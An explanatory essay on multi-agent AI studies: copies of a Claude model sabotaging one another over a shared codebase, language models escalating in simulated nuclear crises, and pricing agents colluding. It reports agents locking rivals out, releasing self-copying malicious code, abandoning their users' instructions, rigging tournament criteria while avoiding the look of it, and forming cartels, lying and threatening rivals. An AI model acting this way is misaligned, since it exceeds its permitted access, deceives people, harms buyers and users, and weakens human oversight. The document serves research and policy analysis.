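Anthropic's experiment with contradictory tasks combined opposed goals with false beliefs. In each run, three copies of one Claude model had four hours to convert the same Python backend into another programming language. Each copy was told to use a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They worked on separate machines, but all three could change the program, which was on a fourth. Anthropic did 120 runs per model. It had seen similar behaviour in real use.

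All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged their rivals' in increasingly aggressive ways, such as shutting down programs, cutting off access and releasing malicious code that copied itself.

An agent whose work keeps disappearing has some reason to be suspicious. Suppose it initially thinks another agent has a 10% chance of being hostile, a 10% chance of having conflicting instructions and an 80% chance of doing something unrelated. Only a hostile agent or one with conflicting instructions would overwrite its work, so once that happens, each possibility has a probability of 50%. The chance of hostility is now well above the 25% at which attacking first became the better choice in the server example, but the overwriting doesn't make hostility any more likely than conflicting instructions. The agent can find out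 which it is by asking, while an attack would make the other agent look for hostility too.

Anthropic classified a conflict as ending by force if an agent locked its rivals out, by passivity if all but one agent refused to continue, and by truce if all three agents agreed on a way to stop. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

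In many of the truces, agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and explained this in notes they left with the code. They apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. When an agent instead became passive, the winner stayed in place and the contradiction between their instructions remained unresolved.

The 98% figure covers only how the runs ended. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often succeeded in locking the other agents out before resolving the conflict productively. In some runs, the winning agent then undid the lockout and agreed to a truce. An agent that has already disabled its rivals can offer peace at little risk, but it gives up an advantage when it restores their access. A lockout on a live system could still do damage before the truce, so a high truce rate doesn't show that a model is safe to leave unsupervised.

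In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter with a tournament they devised. They compared how well the program performed in each language, and the winner kept control of it. The agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The agents assigned to Go and TypeScript lost and accepted the result.

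An agent can do better in such a tournament than in a fight even when the criteria favor a rival. Suppose three equally strong agents fight for control, each with a one-third chance of winning a prize worth 9. Each expects to win 3 on average but loses 2 by fighting, for a net gain of 1. An agent with a 20% chance in a biased tournament expects 1.8, so it still does better by taking part. The agent that sets the criteria gains most, though, as in the persuasion example where the seller chose the test. The losers also abandoned instructions from their users, who had no say in the tournament.

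Anthropic suspects that agents settle such conflicts more easily when they consider how others will react, and when they stop to defer to a human if instructions are ambiguous. It attributes the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to a repeated failure to consider the other agents' goals. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. A version that told the agents about one another's instructions from the start would show how much of the fighting came from false beliefs. All the agents in a run were copies of one Claude model, which may have made it easier for them to agree on a truce once one proposed it. Agents from different companies might find it harder.

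### Rival models in a nuclear crisis

The agents in a second set of experiments had no human to ask for help. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21. Nine games could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won.

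In each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the rival's next move, announced an intended move and chose an actual one, which could differ from the one announced. They moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and population centres. Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000, which the models couldn't see. Accidents sometimes raised a nuclear-level move by one to three steps, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

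The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves when it counts wins.

| Model | Average forecast error | Forecasts within 50 points | Actual move matched announcement | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 66% | 72% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 59% | 75% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 51% | 50% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

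Payne considers the models' predictions generally accurate. But a forecast counts as accurate if it is within 50 points, and all the non-nuclear forms of escalation have values between 3 and 100, so an accurate forecast can still be badly wrong. For example, a model could predict border incursions when its rival launched an all-out conventional war.

The most damaging errors came when a rival changed its behaviour near a deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory at turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without acting on it, which Claude took as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might mask a real strike, yet forecast only another threat. Relying on a rival's past restraint fails when the rival changes its behaviour,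 just as a tally of past moves fails when a long-time cooperator starts to defect.

Claude's moves matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it usually went further than it had announced. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. According to the detailed rules, however, neither side saw the other's announcement until both had moved, so an announcement couldn't mislead the rival about the move it described. It could still affect the model's reputation in later turns.

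In 95% of the games, at least one side reached or passed the level of a tactical nuclear strike, and 76% reached the level of strategic nuclear threats. The first figure may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because it includes threats against cities, which rank higher than a tactical strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident escalated a lesser move by GPT-5.2.

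Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves, and no model used any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Most games ended in a decisive victory before the turn limit.

In one scenario, much like the server example, each side was told that the other was preparing a nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In one game, Claude recognised that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, which international relations scholars call a security dilemma, and chose to de-escalate. In another game with the same scenario, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn.

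### Objections to drawing policy from the crisis games

The rules of Payne's game may explain why no model made a concession. The side that chose the higher-ranked move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and the other side lost the same amount. Proposing a ceasefire ranked below withdrawing all forces to their starting positions, so a model that proposed one would lose territory unless its rival backed down at least as far. Under those rules, escalating can be a best response even for a model with no particular preference for nuclear weapons.

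The effect of deadlines is also uncertain. GPT-5.2's highest move in a typical game rose from 175 points without a deadline to 900 with one. But the deadline games used different scenarios, including the one that urged a first strike and one in which defeat meant the end of the regime. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario, and that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every result. The study had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, as Live Science noted in *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

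*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports a different result from Payne's game. League and Dawson had AI players run two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they found ways to avoid war, even after one side received additional tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons when League and Dawson gave that side the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its terms. This suggests that the objective matters more than any general tendency of the models, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, so League and Dawson can't say which difference from Payne's game was responsible.

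In much larger tests, the answers depended strongly on the question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise real states in single decisions, repeating each question five times. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of answers. All five answers agreed on only 43% of these prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

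These rates are much lower than Payne's 95% partly because they are percentages of answers, while his is a percentage of games. His games averaged about 31 moves, counting both sides. If each move were independent, a model that chose a nuclear threat or strike 8% of the time would do so at least once in about 92% of 31-move games. The highest rate in the benchmark for strikes alone was 1.9%, which would produce at least one strike in about 45% of those games. The number of moves per game therefore probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

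The language a model reasons in can affect whether it attacks. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) had models decide once whether to launch an attack on a rival that couldn't retaliate, in a game where launching always won. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the same English scenario in which it was already certain to win, launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever language the prompt was in, so not all models are this sensitive to language.

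These studies can't be used to predict what a government would do with AI advice in a real crisis. Payne doesn't propose that language models make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of those decisions. The more immediate concern is that models may influence the options and assessments those humans receive. It therefore matters whether escalation comes from the model or from how someone set up the question. League and Dawson propose testing this with a few hundred runs of one scenario on one fixed model version, separately varying whether the players have assigned goals and whether they choose from a menu.

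## When does cooperation among AI agents harm others?

Agents that agree to a truce over shared software have to predict one another, settle on one of several possible arrangements and expect the others to keep to it. Agents need the same abilities to overcharge customers they share, but this is collusion because the customers bear the cost. Fishing agents that limit their catch preserve the lake for everyone who depends on it, while sellers that avoid cutting prices make their buyers pay more.

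In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) simulated a market with four sellers in which the cost to buyers is easy to calculate. The competitive prices are those at which each seller's price is its best response to the others' prices in a single round. The monopoly prices are those that one owner of all four sellers would choose.

| Per round | Competitive prices | Monopoly prices |
|---|---|---|
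| Price | 1.33 | 2.05 |
| Profit of all four sellers | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Value to buyers beyond what they pay | 1.02 | 0.36 |
| Total | 1.35 | 1.16 |

When the sellers move from competitive to monopoly prices, they gain a little under 0.5 and the buyers lose 0.66. The total falls because some buyers go without the product even though they would have paid more than it costs to make.

### How many sellers can hold a high price?

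Suppose n sellers offer the same product at the same cost, and buyers choose the cheapest. If all of them charge the monopoly price, they share the monopoly profit M equally and each gets M/n per round. A seller that charges slightly less takes the whole market and earns almost M, but only once, because the others then cut their prices to cost and nobody earns anything from then on. This is grim trigger again, so with δ as the weight on the next round, holding the high price is at least as good as undercutting if

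(M/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ M, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.875 for eight. Each additional seller reduces every seller's share of the market, but a seller that undercuts the others still takes the whole market.

When products differ, the threshold is lower, because a price cut wins only some of the rivals' customers. In Lee's market, each seller earns 0.201 at monopoly prices and 0.082 at competitive ones, and a seller can earn about 0.355 by undercutting the monopoly price. The threshold for four sellers is (0.355 − 0.201)/(0.355 − 0.082), or about 0.56, compared with 0.75 for identical products.

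Sellers that change their prices often can easily meet these thresholds. Suppose sellers value profit a year from now at 80% of profit today. If eight of them set prices once a year, δ is 0.8, which is too low to sustain a high price, but setting prices monthly raises δ to about 0.98, which is high enough. Impatience will therefore rarely stop pricing software from colluding. Finding a common price without talking is harder, since competing in every round is also an equilibrium.

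### The index of collusion

Economists usually measure collusion by how much of the possible extra profit the sellers get:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit).

An index of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. In Lee's market, sellers that each earn an average profit of 0.14 have an index of (0.14 − 0.082)/(0.201 − 0.082), or about 0.49.

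The index is misleading when prices go too high. If all four sellers charge 3.00, most buyers leave, each seller earns about 0.034, and the index is −0.40. That looks like fierce competition, even though the remaining buyers pay more than a monopolist would charge.

A high index also doesn't show why prices are high. In strict collusion, each seller keeps its price high because it expects the others to punish a cut. But prices may also be high because no seller has tried a lower one. Buyers pay the same in both cases, but a seller that undercuts the others will do well in the second case and badly in the first.

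### Early learning algorithms

The modern debate began with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a running estimate of how much each action will earn in the long run and occasionally tries a random action. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let such programs set prices in repeated competition. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They punished price cuts for a limited time, then gradually returned to high prices. The result held when costs or demand differed between sellers, when the number of sellers changed and when conditions were uncertain.

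In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined how Q-learning works and saw "no immediate reason for alarm". In the journal version, they argue that it finds collusive equilibria only on timescales that don't matter to a firm. They also object that the simulations lock competitors into the same algorithm. A real company could replace software that lost money while experimenting, or choose a program that exploits its rival's.

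Other critics question whether the programs colluded at all. Lee cites Abada and Lambin, who show that prices can stay high because the programs explore too little, and Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, who show that the algorithm's design affects prices. Prices may become competitive if a program also learns from what it would have earned at other prices.

The punishments are the best evidence against the claim that the programs were just stuck at high prices, since a stuck program would have no reason to temporarily lower its price in response to a price cut. Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021) adds that the result doesn't depend on sellers moving at the same time. Programs that took turns also reached collusive equilibria when they had few prices to choose from. With more prices, they increasingly went through cycles that still kept prices above the competitive level. Neither finding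 addresses the objection that learning takes too long.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Lee reports that Assad and colleagues (2024) found that margins at German petrol stations rose by 28% after both stations in a local market of two had adopted pricing software, but did not rise when only one had. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. The increase therefore seems to come from how the two programs responded to each other.

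Stations weren't assigned the software at random, so pairs in which both stations adopted it may have differed from other pairs in ways that also affected prices. The increase was in margins, which are a small part of the pump price. If a station's margin is 10 cents on a litre priced at €1.50, a 28% higher margin raises the price by 2.8 cents, or just under 2%, which still adds up for drivers who buy fuel every week.

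Pricing software can also raise prices without two programs cooperating. Lee cites a study by Brown and MacKay in which prices rose for all sellers when only some could change theirs quickly. A slow seller gains little by cutting its price if a faster rival will match the cut almost immediately.

### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need a long training period in each market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its own notes. The agents couldn't communicate, and the prompt didn't describe how demand worked or mention that the competitor was a computer.

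Both prompts told the agents to maximise long-run profit. One also told them not to undermine profitability, while the other added that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices exceeded the competitive level with both prompts. With the profit-focused wording, profits came close to the monopoly level and prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. With the wording about undercutting, the average price was 1.69, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92, and the index was about 0.55.

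Fish and colleagues asked agents given each prompt whether products usually sell more at lower prices, and the agents said yes every time. The second prompt therefore didn't teach them anything new, but its wording seems to have changed which considerations they acted on.

In February 2026, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the profit-focused prompt and a high level of reasoning. The average price was 1.79 and the index was about 0.43. GPT-5.2's profits were well below the near-monopoly profits GPT-4 earned with the same prompt, but the much more capable model still charged buyers far more than the competitive price.

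To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset finished games to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set prices 0.039 higher on average, about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. The agents' written plans therefore affected their prices, though not by much. Each replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but that alone can't explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

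The agents treated price wars as a greater risk than their rivals' behaviour justified. With the profit-focused prompt, when one agent cut its price by 0.10, the other typically cut its own by about 0.01 in the next round, and eventually by a total of about 0.02 if the first agent kept its lower price. Near the monopoly price, that response offsets only about a fifth of the first agent's gain from cutting. These are averages over ordinary price changes, so a drastic cut might have provoked a harsher response.

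In another test, Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, which should make collusion harder to sustain. The average price hardly changed. They take this as a sign that high prices are robust, but they didn't tell the agents how much less to value later profit. With two sellers in this market, collusion can be sustained as long as δ, the value of next period's profit relative to this period's, is above about 0.39. Even a perfectly rational seller could therefore have followed the instruction and kept its price high.

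Agents bidding in an auction can also collude, at the seller's expense. Two GPT-4 agents that valued the item equally bid against each other in repeated auctions where the highest bidder won and paid its bid. When their prompt included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, they often bid well below the item's value, and each earned an average of 11.5% of that value. When the reminder was instead that higher bids win more often, each earned only 0.6%.

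### Markets that mix different models

Two copies of one model with the same prompt may find a common price easily, but real competitors will often use different models. Lee tested this with inexpensive models from four companies, set to reason as little as possible. Each market had four sellers and lasted 200 rounds, and Lee ran each combination 20 times. Lee counted a run as settled if prices hardly changed in its last 50 rounds.

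| Sellers | Index | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT-5 Nano | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

GPT-5 Nano's index was negative because its sellers' prices usually drifted far above the monopoly level, not because the sellers competed. These high prices hurt sellers and buyers alike. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, all the sellers opened at a price of 3.00 and stayed there. In their notes, they described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, though each was earning less than half of what it would have earned by competing.

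Mixing models doesn't reliably protect buyers. The market with one seller of each kind was close to competitive, but a market with two Gemini and two Claude sellers had the highest index of all. Lee attributes this to the models' opening prices. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. They cut their prices for about 30 rounds and then almost stopped, so markets with Gemini tended to settle at higher prices. This explanation fits the overall pattern, but most of the differences between mixed and unmixed markets could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons.

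The sellers that raised prices did not profit the most. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That small difference shifted profit from each Gemini seller to each DeepSeek seller, by more than a quarter of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Across all the markets, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller after round 30, the Gemini seller lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time. Claude sellers did so only 18% of the time.

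This is hard to reconcile with collusion in the strict sense, because sellers that rarely punish give their rivals little reason to keep prices high. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the other three stayed at the monopoly price would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. These models seem to have missed that opportunity, but more capable models, or the same models with more time to reason, might find it and either compete or learn to punish price cuts.

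In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated Fish and colleagues' two-seller experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. With the profit-focused prompt, prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs and above the monopoly level in about 5%. With the prompt about undercutting, the average price was below the competitive level. Collusion therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and results from one model are weak evidence about another.

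Sellers can also collude by dividing up a market. Lee describes a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which two firms run by language models could each sell two products. Without communicating, each firm withdrew from the product that its rival could make more cheaply. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso on a different kind of collusion, in which a platform and its sellers separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of AI shopping agents.

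### What changes when sellers can talk

Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game where each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that a price war would hurt everyone's margins and offered to coordinate who would serve which niches. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

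When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Matching prices are weak evidence of collusion, because competing sellers with identical products and costs would also charge the same price. How far that price is above cost would be better evidence, but Anthropic doesn't report this or how many games it ran. Lee's market of four Claude sellers had an index of 0.79 without communication, which makes Anthropic's interpretation more plausible, though Lee used a smaller model and a different game.

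The private channel lets the sellers agree on a common price. It doesn't make their promises binding, so they will still keep to a price floor only if δ is high enough. Agents that can talk could also agree on how to respond if one of them prices below the floor.

Training affects how readily agents cooperate in ways that harm others. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Claude formed illegal cartels, lied and threatened rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this partly to training for business tasks and to training meant to help Claude withstand hostile agents. When it left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Agents have also broken rules together in other experiments, and in real incidents in 2026 they coordinated in ways their developers hadn't intended.

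Anderson warns developers not to focus only on preventing collusion. Training agents to work as a team may make them too willing to adopt a group's goals. Training them to compete may lead to conflict and exploitation, and training them to resist influence may make them harder for people to correct.

### Why competition law has trouble with this

A violation of competition law generally requires an agreement, as Lee notes. A shop may look at a competitor's prices and adjust its own, but the two are not allowed to agree on what to charge. In Anthropic's game, the messages about price floors are the kind of evidence a prosecutor would look for. Without the private channel, an investigator would find only public prices, even if buyers paid just as much.

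Banning matching or high prices instead would be difficult, because competing sellers often charge the same price, and a high price may reflect high costs or strong demand. A court could order two companies to stop talking to each other, but it would make little sense to order them to ignore each other's prices.

Intent is also hard to establish. Fish and colleagues quote Klein's warning that such cases may be very difficult to prosecute, because a business may not know what strategy its algorithm has learned. Asking the algorithm doesn't help, either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, its answer was no, although GPT-4 agents had already set near-monopoly prices in their experiment. Lee's results also make blame harder to assign, since the seller that pushed prices up gained less than the rivals that followed it.

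Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official responsible for criminal antitrust enforcement, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" and that companies need to understand how their pricing technology works. This puts pressure on companies to monitor their agents, but it doesn't remove the need to prove an agreement.

Courts and legislators have mostly dealt with competitors that share software or data. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a US appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software, because each had licensed it independently and was free to ignore its recommendations. The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 over software that used competing landlords' private data to recommend rents, and in November 2025 proposed a settlement that would restrict the use of such data. A New York law that took effect in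 December 2025 bans landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates between them. A California law in force since January 2026 bans using shared pricing algorithms as part of a conspiracy and makes price-fixing lawsuits harder to dismiss early. Two sellers that separately deploy language models and watch only public prices may fall outside all these rules.

### Remedies that don't depend on proving an agreement

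Telling agents not to collude seems to be the weakest remedy. In Garra's experiments, a warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Lee describes a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but a prohibition in the prompt did not.

Garra also tried charging sellers the damages they could expect to pay, which brought prices close to the competitive level. The penalty follows a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which damages that grow with the overcharge lower a cartel's price, but a fixed fine doesn't. If a court makes sellers repay three times what they overcharged, and they get caught a third of the time, they can expect to lose everything they gain by overcharging, however high the price. To set these damages, a court would still have to estimate what the competitive price would have been.

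Adding a seller that set its prices at random had the largest effect, pushing prices below the competitive benchmark for that market. Lee's sellers, which rarely responded to being undercut, would probably also be vulnerable to a newcomer that charged less. Garra calls the evidence preliminary, and it comes from one model in a simulation where a new seller could enter at no cost.
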